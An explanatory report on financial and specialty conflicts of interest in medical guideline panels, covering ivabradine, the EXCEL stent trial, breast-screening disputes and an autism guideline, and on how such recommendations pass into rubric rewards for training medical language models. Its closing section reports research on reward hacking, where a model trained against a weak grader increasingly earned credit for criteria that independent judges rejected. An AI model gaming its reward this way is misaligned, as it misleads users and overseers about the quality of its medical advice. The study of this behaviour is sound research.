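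Of the 93 studies in the Cochrane review, 92 were observational and one was a randomised trial, according to DocCheck's *Pharma-Tricks* (2026). Companies may spend more on doctors who already like their drugs, which would produce some of the association between gifts and prescribing. The reviewers still rated some of their findings as high-certainty. They marked the evidence down for risk of bias and imprecision, then raised the rating because effects were large and because larger or more frequent gifts went with stronger effects in 79% of the studies examined. Bone (2026), in *Industry gifts and payments can influence prescribing, Cochrane review finds*, reports that the reviewers called promotion likely "associated with harmful outcomes". This wording is more cautious than the headline of Cochrane's own announcement.

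The review weakens the argument that doctors are too experienced to be influenced by payments. It does not give a figure for guideline panels, which work differently. A doctor can choose a drug alone in a few minutes, whereas a panel member usually sees a summary of the evidence, has to persuade colleagues and puts their name to a published document. These safeguards may reduce the influence of a payment, but a panel's mistake affects many more patients than one doctor's.

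According to the review, doctors paid by drug companies depart from guidelines more often. Such research uses the guideline as the standard for good care, so it can't detect influence on the guideline itself. If a panel had already made a company's drug its first choice, a doctor who prescribed it after a lunch bought by that company would count as following the guideline.

The review found that hospitals' conflict-of-interest policies, which restrict contact with companies, probably make prescribing more appropriate. The FDA comparison offers only suggestive evidence on whether similar rules improve a panel's recommendations.

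### Ivabradine and the European Society of Cardiology

BMJ Group's *Eminent cardiologist involved in treatment guidelines received £50m from drug research contracts* summarises a 2026 investigation into an unusually large conflict of interest. In 2006, the British cardiologist Kim Fox became president of the European Society of Cardiology and chaired the task force for a guideline on angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The guideline recommended the drug ivabradine as an alternative for patients who could not tolerate beta blockers.

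Between 2006 and 2015, Fox and his wife, Karen Summers, received more than £50m as co-directors of Heart Research, a company that runs clinical trials under contract. Heart Research helped run at least three trials of ivabradine, a drug made by the French company Servier. The society had asked the guideline's authors to disclose their conflicts, but the published guideline did not identify what Fox had disclosed.

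The £50m is a ten-year total, so it doesn't show how much Fox had received when the task force made its decision. But expected income can also be a conflict under the risk-based definition.

After a Danish television documentary reported on the case in September 2024, the society reviewed the guideline. It judged the recommendations "appropriate" and found "no evidence to suggest a bias towards ivabradine". In March 2025, its ethics committee found that Fox had failed to meet his ethical obligations and called his behaviour severe misconduct. Fox rejects this finding and has resigned from the society. He says he always declared his conflicts and that the committee should not apply rules from 2024 to events between 2006 and 2008.

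Fox's objection has some force, because the society admits that its declaration process was relatively lax at the time. But Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Fehlverhalten bei ESC-Leitlinie aufgedeckt* (2026) points out that in 2003 the first version of AGREE, the instrument for appraising guidelines, already included the principle that members with conflicts should not influence the final recommendations.

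A declaration can also leave out the amount paid, which is what a reader most needs to know. In *Study assessing the morbidity-mortality benefits of the If inhibitor ivabradine*, a set of slides on a later ivabradine trial, Fox declared "honoraria, fees, travel expenses from Servier". A statement like this identifies the company, but the payments could total a few hundred pounds or several million.

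The 2006 recommendation has some support from outside the society. European regulators had licensed ivabradine in 2005 for the same group, angina patients unable to take beta blockers, according to *Ivabradine drug utilization study in five European countries*. A licence is weaker support than a second guideline would be, because it means that regulators considered the benefits greater than the risks, not that doctors should prefer the drug to alternatives.

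Two later trials were less encouraging. BEAUTIFUL tested ivabradine in 10,917 patients with coronary artery disease and a weakened heart. The drug did not significantly reduce the main outcome, which combined cardiovascular death with hospital admission for heart attack or heart failure. The European Society of Cardiology's press release from its 2008 congress, *With the BEAUTIFUL Results, Procoralan (ivabradine) is the First Antianginal Treatment*, instead led with a 36% fall in hospital admissions for heart attack in the subgroup of patients whose hearts beat faster than 70 times a minute. Fox, who chaired the trial's executive committee, said ivabradine was the first angina drug shown to reduce heart attacks.

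When a trial misses its main outcome, a good result in a subgroup is usually a reason to run another trial rather than a firm finding. According to a note on the release, an investigator wrote it and it may not reflect the society's opinion.

The other trial, SIGNIFY, included 12,049 patients with symptomatic angina. The UK safety notice *Ivabradine (Procoralan) in the symptomatic treatment of angina* reports that 3.4% of those taking ivabradine died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack each year, compared with 2.9% of those taking a placebo, a difference of five patients per 1,000. An earlier notice, *Ivabradine* (2014), notes that the trial used doses above the licensed range.

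The European Medicines Agency (2014) responded with measures to reduce the risk of heart problems, but still considered the drug's benefits greater than its risks in the approved uses. SIGNIFY therefore undermines the 2008 claims for ivabradine more than it undermines the narrower 2006 advice. It can't show that the task force misread its evidence, because the trial results did not exist when the task force wrote.

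The society's review doesn't settle the matter either, partly because it examined the society's own guideline. It found no evidence of bias, but that doesn't show that a task force without conflicts of interest would have made the same recommendation. John Martin, a former vice president of the society, has called for a thorough public investigation.

### EXCEL and the dispute over stents

The second case concerns a recommendation on treating disease of the left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart muscle. The financial ties were public, but the recommendation itself was in doubt. Doctors can hold a narrowed artery open with a stent, a small mesh tube, or direct blood around the narrowing with bypass surgery.

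MDedge's *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL* describes two large trials that reached opposite conclusions. EXCEL's three-year results supported stents as an alternative to surgery, while NOBLE favoured surgery. The two trials counted outcomes differently. NOBLE included repeat procedures, used the standard "universal" definition of a heart attack, and left out heart attacks linked to the procedure.

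A joint panel of the European Society of Cardiology and the European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery had to decide between the two treatments. For patients with less complex disease, its draft gave both the top rating for strength and for evidence. Panel members disagreed, and in October 2017 the cardiology society asked an outside reviewer for an opinion.

The reviewer, James Brophy of McGill University, estimated a 73% chance that stents led to at least two more deaths, strokes or heart attacks per 100 patients than surgery. He thought most patients would care about that difference, so he advised against giving the treatments the same rating. He called the draft "misleading in its present form". The panel kept the equal rating in the final 2018 guideline. US guidelines did not rate the two treatments equally for any group of patients with left main disease.

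About a third of the panel had declared payments from stent manufacturers to themselves or their institutions, as had the lead author of the section on left main disease. Pieter Kappetein, a principal investigator of EXCEL, oversaw the guideline for the surgeons' association until he left midway to work for the stent maker Medtronic. Stuart Head, a surgeon on the panel and Kappetein's former research fellow, was the main author of a meta-analysis that found stents as good as surgery, which three EXCEL investigators co-wrote. Another draft meta-analysis available to the panel had found worse results with the types of stent used in EXCEL.

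Some of these ties are intellectual interests, which a search of payment records would not reveal. *The path for medical associations to sponsor trustworthy guidelines* lists them as "academic bias", separately from industry funding.

Nick Freemantle, a statistical reviewer for the surgeons' association, never saw Brophy's review and believed he had received only the evidence that supported the panel's conclusion. Barbara Casadei, then president of the cardiology society, disputed the criticism and said that all the surgical members and the association's council had approved the guideline. Their approval shows that surgeons as well as cardiologists supported the equal rating, but it doesn't address Freemantle's complaint about what the reviewers had seen.

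Three weeks after the guideline came out, an EXCEL investigator presented four-year results showing that 10.3% of patients had died after receiving a stent and 7.4% after surgery. In 2019, the surgeons' association withdrew its support for the left main chapter after the BBC programme *Newsnight* gave it information about the trial. *Surgeons withdraw support for heart disease advice* includes the association's statement, which said the recommendation was "unsafe" if the information proved correct. The association also has an interest here, since its members perform bypass operations.

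The case against this recommendation is stronger than the case against the ivabradine advice, even though the known payments were less remarkable. Brophy objected before publication, using data the panel could have considered, and the conclusion in another country's guidelines was different. This doesn't prove that money from stent makers decided the outcome, since two large trials conflicted and Brophy himself assumed that the panel had other reviews and followed the majority opinion.

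### Conflicted, biased or wrong

Calling a guideline "compromised" can mean several things, and an auditor needs different evidence for each. The table applies these meanings to the invented international panel that recommended class A tablets.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Class A tablets |
|---|---|---|
| The process was conflicted | Disclosures, payment records, members' roles and votes | Established: six of 15 members had industry ties, including a co-chair |
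| The conflict changed the recommendation | A comparison with what the panel would have done without it | Unknown |
| The recommendation is wrong | The trials, later evidence and other panels' reasoning | Doubtful as a first choice: the evidence is low-certainty, and a government guideline prefers an older medicine |

The middle claim is the hardest to prove for a single guideline. Minutes might show members changing their minds after a conflicted colleague spoke, or successive drafts might show a recommendation becoming stronger without new evidence. An independent panel could also answer the same question using only the studies available at the time. If it reached a different answer, bias would be more plausible, though reasonable panels can disagree.

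A recommendation can be wrong without any conflict of interest, so checking a panel's finances won't catch every error. Lima and colleagues describe a 2021 European guideline that did not recommend a group of drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors for one type of heart failure. Trials published shortly after the panel's deadline showed that the drugs reduce hospital admissions, but the guideline hadn't changed by February 2023.

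Conversely, a conflicted panel can give good advice, and a payment can even push it towards the right answer. If new trials showed that class A tablets clearly prevented more deaths than the older medicine, the criterion would be sound despite the co-chair's fees. The auditor should therefore record judgements about the panel and the medicine separately. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a good recommendation for a bad one because of a large payment, or trust a poor one because the panel received no payments.

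## How specialty interests shape recommendations

A panel member who has never taken money from a company can still gain from a recommendation. Specialists earn their living from particular tests and operations, have often built careers studying them, and see an unusual selection of patients. Researchers know much less about the effects of these interests than about those of industry payments, and they disagree about which of these interests are conflicts of interest.

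### How an interest works without a payment

Specialty interests shape recommendations most directly through income. A surgeon who is paid for each knee operation loses work if a guideline advises patients to try exercise first.

Professional standing can matter even to doctors on a fixed salary. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) describes "guild interests", in which members of a profession protect its role or dominance. Its example is the debate between physiotherapists and orthopaedic surgeons over whether physiotherapy or surgery works better for knee osteoarthritis. Income and standing often go together. Science-Based Medicine's *Mammography and the acute discomfort of change*, written by a surgeon, recalls that some surgeons resisted needle biopsies for breast cancer because radiologists would then do more of them.

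Researchers can also become attached to their own findings. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues give the extreme case of William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. McBride became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did the same, falsified data to support the claim and lost his medical licence. A milder attachment might lead a panel member to judge flaws in their own trial too leniently.

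The last influence is which patients a specialist sees. Suppose that 1,000 people develop back pain and 900 recover within weeks. A spinal surgeon meets only some of the other 100, and may come to think that back pain usually lasts and often needs an operation. Screening creates a similar problem. Some of the cancers it finds would never have caused harm, but nobody can tell which, so a doctor who treats one of them may believe the treatment saved the patient's life. This limited experience is not strictly an interest, since the doctor gains nothing from it, but it can push a recommendation in the same direction as an interest would, and no disclosure form covers it.

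### What payment registers leave out

Open Payments and similar registers don't include fees for treating patients, a profession's standing or a researcher's beliefs. They list a company's grant for a trial but would not list a government grant for the same trial.

| Influence | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|
| Income from a service | The member's specialty, clinical post and private practice |
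| Professional standing | The mix of professions on the panel, and the issuing society's public campaigns |
| Attachment to own research | Publication lists and earlier guidelines |
| Seeing only referred patients | Where the member works and how patients get there |

Studies of industry payments can miss other conflicts of interest, as breast screening shows. A group led by Tyler Combs compared guideline authors who advise cautious screening with those who advise earlier or more frequent screening. Yee reports in *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* that the group found financial conflicts "equally rare" on both sides, so company payments are a poor explanation for why the guidelines differ. But a study of this kind would count a radiologist who reads mammograms all day and takes nothing from industry as having no conflict.

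Even a member's profession can be hard to establish. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a review of 431 specialty-society guidelines, 67% of which did not report what types of professionals took part.

Disclosures help less with specialty interests than with company money. The form that many medical journals use has 12 items on financial interests and one on everything else, according to Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues. They also cite a study of 200 clinical trials in which 57% disclosed financial interests and 4% disclosed non-financial ones. Among 176 World Health Organization guidelines, 35 (20%) disclosed a non-financial interest. These figures probably reflect what people are asked to report as much as what interests they have.

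### Radiologists and breast-screening guidelines

The main study of specialty interests on guideline panels is small. In *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (2012), Norris, Burda and colleagues searched for guidelines published between January 2005 and June 2011 on mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk of breast cancer. They found 12 guidelines, with 178 physician authors, and recorded whether each guideline recommended routine screening and whether a radiologist had helped write it.

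| Guideline authors | Recommended routine screening | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No radiologist | 3 | 4 | 7 |

All five guidelines with a radiologist recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven without one (43%). Dividing 100% by 43% gives a risk ratio of 2.33. The 2020 Cochrane review reports 2.10 for the same study, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 4.77. The difference seems to come from a standard correction for tables with an empty cell, which adds half a guideline to each of the four counts:

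(5.5 ÷ 6) ÷ (3.5 ÷ 8) = 2.10

The same correction reproduces Cochrane's interval, which runs from slightly fewer recommendations for screening when a radiologist takes part to almost five times as many. Norris and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 6.05, with an interval from 0.57 to infinity. Their interval has no upper limit because every guideline involving a radiologist recommended routine screening.

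With so few guidelines, this pattern could plausibly be due to chance. If radiologists had joined five of the 12 panels at random, all five would have been among the eight that recommended routine screening about 7% of the time (56 of 792 possible combinations). One more guideline with a radiologist and the opposite advice would have weakened the result considerably.

Primary care physicians made up 38% of authors on guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90% on those that did not (P = 0.01). *Conflicting guidelines for screening mammography*, an earlier conference abstract by Burda, Holmer and colleagues, reports that each additional recent publication on breast disease by the lead author multiplied the odds of a recommendation for routine screening by 2.32.

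The three pieces of evidence aren't independent, because a panel with more radiologists has less room for family doctors, and a lead author with many papers on breast disease is likely to be a specialist. The study also can't show whether panel members' specialties influenced the recommendations, because a society that already favours screening may invite radiologists expecting them to agree.

The study makes it plausible that a panel's mix of specialties affects its advice, which gives an auditor good reason to record that mix. The size of the effect can't be reliably estimated from this study, and there is little other evidence. Lima and colleagues note that the evidence for treating intellectual conflicts as a problem rests largely on these 12 guidelines.

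It also can't show which panels were right. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) raised its starting age for routine mammography from 40 to 50 in 2009, as *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* recounts. In 2024 the task force lowered the age back to 40, closer to what the panels with radiologists had recommended.

### Breast screening every year or every two years

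The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) determines which preventive services US insurers must cover. Its *Our Members* describes a panel of 16 volunteer experts in prevention, evidence-based medicine and primary care. The American College of Radiology (ACR) is the radiologists' specialty society. The table compares USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2024) with ACR's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines May Cost Lives*, a 2026 statement issued with the Society of Breast Imaging.

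| | American College of Radiology | US Preventive Services Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Starting age at average risk | 40, after a risk assessment by 25 | 40 |
| Interval | Every year | Every two years |
| After age 74 | Screening still reduces deaths | Not enough evidence either way |
| Extra scans for dense breasts | Needed to find some cancers | Not enough evidence either way |
| Main reason for the interval | Yearly screening saves the most lives | Two-yearly screening has a better balance of benefits and harms |

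The two bodies now agree on the starting age, so most of their disagreement is about frequency. Radiologists also have the most at stake there. A woman who follows the college's advice from 40 to 74 has 35 mammograms, compared with 18 under the task force's advice.

The task force found no randomised trial that compared yearly with two-yearly screening and reported deaths or illness. The closest was a Finnish trial of 14,765 people in their forties, which compared yearly with three-yearly invitations and found similar numbers of deaths from breast cancer. In US registry data, women screened every year were no less likely to have a cancer found at an advanced stage than women screened every two years. In computer models, two-yearly screening prevented more deaths for each false alarm. The task force counts false alarms, unnecessary treatment and radiation as harms, and does not consider the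 cost of screening.

The US Preventive Services Task Force's case for starting breast cancer screening at 40 is less secure than the agreement on that age suggests. In the trials, screening women aged 39 to 49 reduced breast cancer deaths by 8%, but the confidence interval included no effect. The task force relied on a recent rise in breast cancer among women in their forties and on models, which estimated 1.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening if they start at 40 instead of 50.

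The college considers this advice an improvement, but its response to the final version said it does "not go far enough". It argues that critics overstate the harms of screening. By its account, extra images usually resolve a false alarm, the anxiety is brief, and well-designed studies find that 10% or less of breast cancers are overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. It also points out that the US death rate from breast cancer has fallen by 40% since screening became widespread, and that regularly screened women have a 47% lower risk of dying from the disease within 20 years of diagnosis.

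The last two figures probably overstate the effect of screening, because treatment has improved over the same period and women who attend regularly may be healthier or better off than women who don't. The task force cites an analysis of three Swedish trials that found a 15% reduction. That figure may be too low for women who attend every time, because trials usually also count women who were offered screening but didn't attend.

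In April 2026, the American College of Physicians, whose members are specialists in internal medicine, issued its own screening advice. HealthDay's *ACP updates breast cancer screening recommendations* (2026) reports that it recommends a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74, or 13 in all. The radiologists' college responded with its strongest claim, that this schedule could cause up to 10,000 additional deaths a year. That is almost a quarter of the 43,170 US breast cancer deaths the task force estimates for 2023.

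The 10,000 figure comes from a 2011 article by R. Edward Hendrick and Mark Helvie. Hendrick also co-authored *Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations Inclusive of All Women at Average Risk* (Monticciolo, Malak and colleagues, 2021), the guideline behind the college's advice, and five of the 20 references in the college's statement. This doesn't discredit the figure, since an expert in a small field can hardly avoid citing their own work, but it is an intellectual interest that a search of payment records would not find.

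The radiologists asked the physicians' college to "defer to breast cancer diagnosis and treatment experts". This request has some merit, because specialists know the tests, can spot an outdated assumption in a model, and see what happens to women whose cancers are found late. The radiologists also say that most other national societies, especially those with expertise in cancer, disagree with the physicians. But several of those societies represent doctors who diagnose or treat breast cancer, so counting the societies overstates how independent their agreement is.

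Expertise also can't settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each death prevented. A radiologist regularly sees cancers that an earlier scan might have caught, while a family doctor probably sees more of the women who were called back for nothing. Each may sincerely give more weight to the harm they know. But the values of the women being screened should decide the question. The radiologists cite useful evidence on this, research in which nearly all women who had had a false alarm still supported regular screening. Women treated for a harmless cancer are harder to survey because they don't know their cancer was harmless.

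### An autism guideline written mostly by one profession

A specialty interest can also affect what a guideline leaves out. *Who Defines Autism Care?* (Merahn and Sohl, 2026) criticises a guideline on assessing autistic children that the Council of Autism Service Providers and the Association of Professional Behavior Analysts first released in March 2026. The guideline is for behaviour analysts, who provide therapy aimed at changing behaviour and teaching skills. Of its 24 listed contributors, 19 were certified behaviour analysts. None was a paediatrician, child psychiatrist or speech-language pathologist, and neither autistic people nor their families were represented.

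Merahn and Sohl compared the guideline with the IOM standards and with an international list of abilities and needs that matter in autism, developed with help from people in ten disciplines. They found nine areas missing from the guideline, including trauma, physical health, motor development and how children process sound, touch and other sensations. They worry that insurers use such guidelines to decide which care to pay for.

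Omissions are easy to overlook in an audit. A guideline could have good evidence for every recommendation it makes, yet include no recommendation to check whether a child's outbursts come from pain. A rubric based on that guideline would have no criterion for pain either. To find such gaps, an auditor can compare the guideline with one from a different profession.

Merahn and Sohl are physicians, and their remedy would give paediatricians and psychiatrists a larger role in writing autism guidelines. They warn that narrow guidelines may displace doctors' judgement. They contrast trade associations, which exist to advance a sector, with specialty societies, which they say depend on scientific rigour for their credibility. The breast-screening dispute suggests that this distinction is less clear. None of this affects the count of 19 out of 24, which anyone can check against the contributor list.

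Behaviour analysts can reasonably argue that a guideline for one profession should concentrate on what its members are trained to assess. This defence is weaker if an insurer treats the document as a guide to everything an autistic child needs. The critique examines the guideline's methods and coverage, but does not measure whether children assessed under it received worse care.

### Whether these interests are conflicts

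Some researchers argue that non-financial interests should not count as conflicts of interest. Lisa Bero, who co-authored both the 12-guideline study and the Cochrane review, argued this with Quinn Grundy in the 2016 article *Why having a (nonfinancial) interest is not a conflict of interest*. As Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues summarise the debate, a doctor can refuse a consulting fee but can't give up their training or beliefs. Everyone on a panel has such interests, so a rule covering all of them would label everyone as conflicted. Excluding people for their views could also be unfair and make panels less diverse.

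The opposing argument is that these interests can be as strong an incentive as money. If a conflict rule is meant to reduce the risk of biased advice, it makes little sense to restrict a member who received a $2,000 speaking fee and ignore one whose reputation depends on the treatment.

Much of the disagreement comes from grouping different kinds of interest together. Income from performing a procedure can be estimated and rises or falls with the recommendation, so the objection that an interest is internal and impossible to measure hardly applies to it. The IOM standard already lists such income with commercial interests. A panel member's general outlook as a surgeon or a family doctor is much harder to treat as a conflict. Authorship of a trial that the panel must appraise falls somewhere between the two, though it is easy to verify.

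Real cases seldom involve only one kind of interest. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues illustrate specialty interests with the EXCEL trial, which compared stents with bypass surgery. After five years, more patients had died in the stent group, the manuscript played this down, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned before publication. But a stent manufacturer had funded the trial and employed some of its authors, so we can't tell from this case how much the cardiologists' attachment to their own procedure contributed.

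Disclosure is also a problem when an interest is private. In a Danish debate about male circumcision, one suggestion was that authors state their position on the practice instead of their religion. A guideline panel could similarly ask members before the first meeting what they think the recommendation should be. Members would then disclose the relevant opinion without having to explain where it came from.

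### Mixed panels, methodologists and advisers without a vote

The Institute of Medicine recommends panels that balance several professions and include patients. General practitioners are especially useful for countering referral bias, because they see the people who recovered without a specialist. Balance is hard to judge, however, as the current dispute over the US Preventive Services Task Force shows.

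In September 2026, Health Secretary Kennedy named eight new members to the task force, which had last met a year earlier (Reuters, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members*, 2026). *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members* (Stein, 2026) calls the appointment of specialists instead of experts in prevention and general medicine a major departure. The new members include a radiologist, two cardiologists and a pediatric oncologist, according to a news post quoted in *RFK Jr. Names 8 New Members to Medicine Task Force* (LampLighter, 2026). The American Medical Association responded that a strong primary care voice must remain central to the panel's work.

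Adding specialists could be defended as the kind of mixture the IOM wanted. The counterargument comes from a specialist, the gastroenterologist and epidemiologist David Ransohoff. In a headline accompanying The Cancer Letter's *As trust in USPSTF erodes, cancer screening is in peril* (2026), he says that "objective, detached methodologists" are best at describing the evidence fairly. The 2024 breast-screening advice predates the new appointments.

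Appointing a methodologist as chair keeps control of the discussion away from the people who provide the service. This safeguard works only if the methodologist has no stake in the recommendation. The methodologist on the invented diabetes panel had published papers in favour of class A tablets, so would be a poor choice for chair.

Other organisations let specialists contribute but restrict what they decide. The European achalasia panel takes advice from leading experts who have no vote. Like the European encephalitis panel, Cochrane does not let authors appraise their own studies in its systematic reviews. This rule addresses researchers' attachment to their own work but not the income specialists earn from a procedure.

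There is little evidence on which arrangement produces better advice. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Akl, Karl and Guyatt in which methodologists and subject-matter experts disagreed about how panels should manage conflicts.

Strict rules can also leave a panel with too few voters and too little expertise. If the invented panel of 15 took the vote away from everyone with an industry tie, an intellectual interest or income from a relevant clinic, only a general practitioner, a pharmacist, a nurse and a patient could still vote. A group seems to need about six members to make reliable judgements, and none of these four specialises in diabetes. Organisers who want both expertise and independence have to recruit for them before the panel first meets, for example by finding diabetes specialists on fixed salaries who have not worked on the drugs in question.

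## What a conflicted criterion teaches a model in training

A panel's recommendation enters a model's training as one line of a rubric, with points attached. What the model learns depends on how much of the recommendation remains in the criterion and on how the training procedure uses the points to change the model.

### What the criterion leaves out

In this invented example, the provenance record for class A tablets includes a conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence, the members' votes and the society's funding. The rubric criterion includes only the recommended drug and a value of six points.

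Omitting the strength of the recommendation from the criterion affects the model most directly. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would choose class A tablets once they understood the options, which fits a conditional recommendation. If the criterion gives six points for recommending class A tablets in every conversation, the model scores highest by recommending them to all 100. A physician could avoid this by writing a separate rubric for each patient, but only if the conversation reveals what the patient wants.

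The criterion also drops any dissent on the panel, along with the disclosures that a doctor could have weighed.

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converted 841 US guideline documents into 2,793 small programs that take a patient's details and return the recommended action. A language model extracted the patients each recommendation covers, the action, any exceptions and, where available, the evidence grade. The team then discarded anything it couldn't express as a rule linking conditions to an action, which would probably exclude a statement that the evidence is too weak to recommend either option. The team also treated guidelines with the same disease and population as duplicates and kept the newest, which could remove an older guideline that disagreed.

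In the reinforcement learning stage, a properly formatted answer received a reward of 1 if its action matched the program's and 0 if it didn't. The reward was therefore the same for strong and weak recommendations.

Some graders also have instructions not to question the source. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tests models on discussions by tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. In one of its reward rubrics, the grader must judge an answer only against the board's stated conclusion, and must not "replace the source panel's statements with outside medical knowledge". This probably makes grading more consistent, but an answer that corrects the board's mistake can't earn credit for the correction.

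Points could restore some of the lost information if developers based them on the evidence, but many don't. The 29 general criteria that Yang and colleagues use as rewards all count equally. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a branching set of more than 100 yes-or-no health criteria that can also serve as a training reward. Each branch divides its weight equally among the items below it. With four main branches, a criterion in a branch of two gets an eighth of the total weight and a criterion in a branch of ten gets a fortieth, regardless of the evidence for either.

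### From points to advantages

Another hypothetical rubric has 20 points and no penalties. It gives 7 points for recommending drug A first, 5 for asking about kidney disease and 8 for other content. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1.00. An otherwise identical answer that recommends a different drug first scores 13 ÷ 20, or 0.65.

Many training procedures don't use these scores directly. Group relative policy optimisation, which Mahmoud and colleagues used, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, give the formula, here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

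advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose half of the answers in a group recommend drug A and the answers are otherwise equally good. The mean reward is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.175, so the advantage is +1 for answers that recommend drug A and −1 for those that don't.

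If a developer learns that the evidence is weak and cuts the criterion from 7 points to 1, the rubric's total falls to 14 and the scores become 1.00 and 0.93. In a test, the cut would reduce the penalty for choosing another drug from 0.35 to 0.07. But training divides each score's difference from the mean (0.964) by the standard deviation (0.036), so the advantages are still +1 and −1.

The criterion's effect depends more on how the answers in a group split than on how many points it carries. If two of eight answers recommend drug A, those two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight recommend it, or none do, the criterion has no effect on that group.

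The number of points matters again once the answers also differ on other criteria. The next table shows a group of four answers that differ in the drug and in whether they ask about kidney disease.

| Answer | Score, drug A worth 7 | Advantage | Score, drug A worth 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, asks about kidneys | 1.00 | +1.39 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| Drug A, doesn't ask | 0.75 | +0.23 | 0.64 | −0.78 |
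| Another drug, asks | 0.65 | −0.23 | 0.93 | +0.78 |
| Another drug, doesn't ask | 0.40 | −1.39 | 0.57 | −1.18 |

With 7 points for drug A, training favours an answer that names it without asking about the kidneys over one that asks and names another drug. With 1 point, the order reverses. When the choice of drug is unrelated to the other criteria, the average gap in advantage between answers with and without drug A is:

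gap = the criterion's points ÷ the standard deviation of the group's total points

In the table, cutting the criterion's points by 86% reduces the gap by 76%, from 1.63 to 0.39. When half the answers recommend drug A and nothing else varies, the standard deviation is half the criterion's points, so the gap is 2 regardless of how many points the criterion is worth.

This arithmetic means a small criterion could gain influence during training. Once the model asks about kidney disease every time, the points for that question stop varying, and the 1 point for drug A accounts for more of the differences in score between responses. Procedures that don't divide by the spread of scores avoid this problem.

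### Learning from examples as well as rewards

A reward can only favour answers that the model already writes. If a model never recommends drug A, no answer in the sampled group can earn the points for recommending it, so the model learns nothing from the criterion.

Bhatt and Zitnik encountered this limit when they trained Qwen3-14B to follow decision steps, mostly from cancer guidelines. The untrained model scored 47.2 for guideline adherence. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples, raised the score to 71.3. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the same steps then added only 0.3 points. Their own method, which continues the supervised training alongside the reward, reached 73.5.

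These rewards compared reasoning steps with a guideline rather than a rubric, so the proportions may differ for rubric rewards. Still, an auditor who checks only the rubric could miss worked examples that developers took from the same guideline. A model might learn from those examples to prefer drug A, and the reward might then only reinforce that preference.

Developers may also write such examples in response to rubric scores. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a healthcare model from Kimi-K2.6. On HealthBench, Kimi-K2.6 lost more points by leaving out required content than through penalties. Its best attempt at a question scored about the same as its average attempt, so selecting its best answers helped little. A software agent therefore generated training examples that included the missing kinds of content, without using the benchmark's questions.

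The score rose from 0.503 to 0.662 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.368 on HealthBench Hard, a harder subset of the original test. An earlier version had also raised both averages, but the team rejected it because some answers became much worse.

Chen and colleagues did not report how many of the omitted points were treatment recommendations. But if a rubric gave points for drug A and the model left it out, the same process would treat the omission as a gap to fill unless someone first asked whether the points were justified.

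### Why rubrics tend to favour doing more

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what the grader had to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the grader to verify that the answer is correct or avoids something carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include more easily than they can anticipate every way an answer could go wrong.

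Rubrics use penalties less than rewards, which may matter for conflicts of interest because companies and specialties mostly gain from recommendations to act. Advice to treat is easily turned into a criterion that rewards an answer for recommending the treatment, while advice to hold back often needs a penalty, although a rubric writer could also reward an answer for explaining why a patient needs no scan. Nobody seems to have counted how often each kind of recommendation becomes a criterion.

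*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a high-risk test that the patient didn't need raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so these two smaller changes can't be counted as real effects.

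In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error at a time into answers to three medical benchmarks. The most common result was no change in the rubric score. On HealthBench, the measure of how reliably the original answer outscored the altered one was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments because their writers had anticipated those errors, but they were much less likely to cover wrong doses or added diagnoses.

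A rubric built on a guideline could penalise a model for choosing a different drug from the panel's, but not for adding something unnecessary to the panel's plan.

However, a model that recommends too much care may not have learned this from a guideline panel. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models favoured more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did. To attribute the excess to a conflicted source guideline, a researcher would have to compare the model with one trained on a different source.

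### Reward hacking in medical training

Reward hacking happens when a model raises its reward while doing worse on what the reward is meant to measure. Two experiments in 2026 examined it in medical models.

In May, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, three leading models from different companies judged the same answers. The team calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training grader that all three judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

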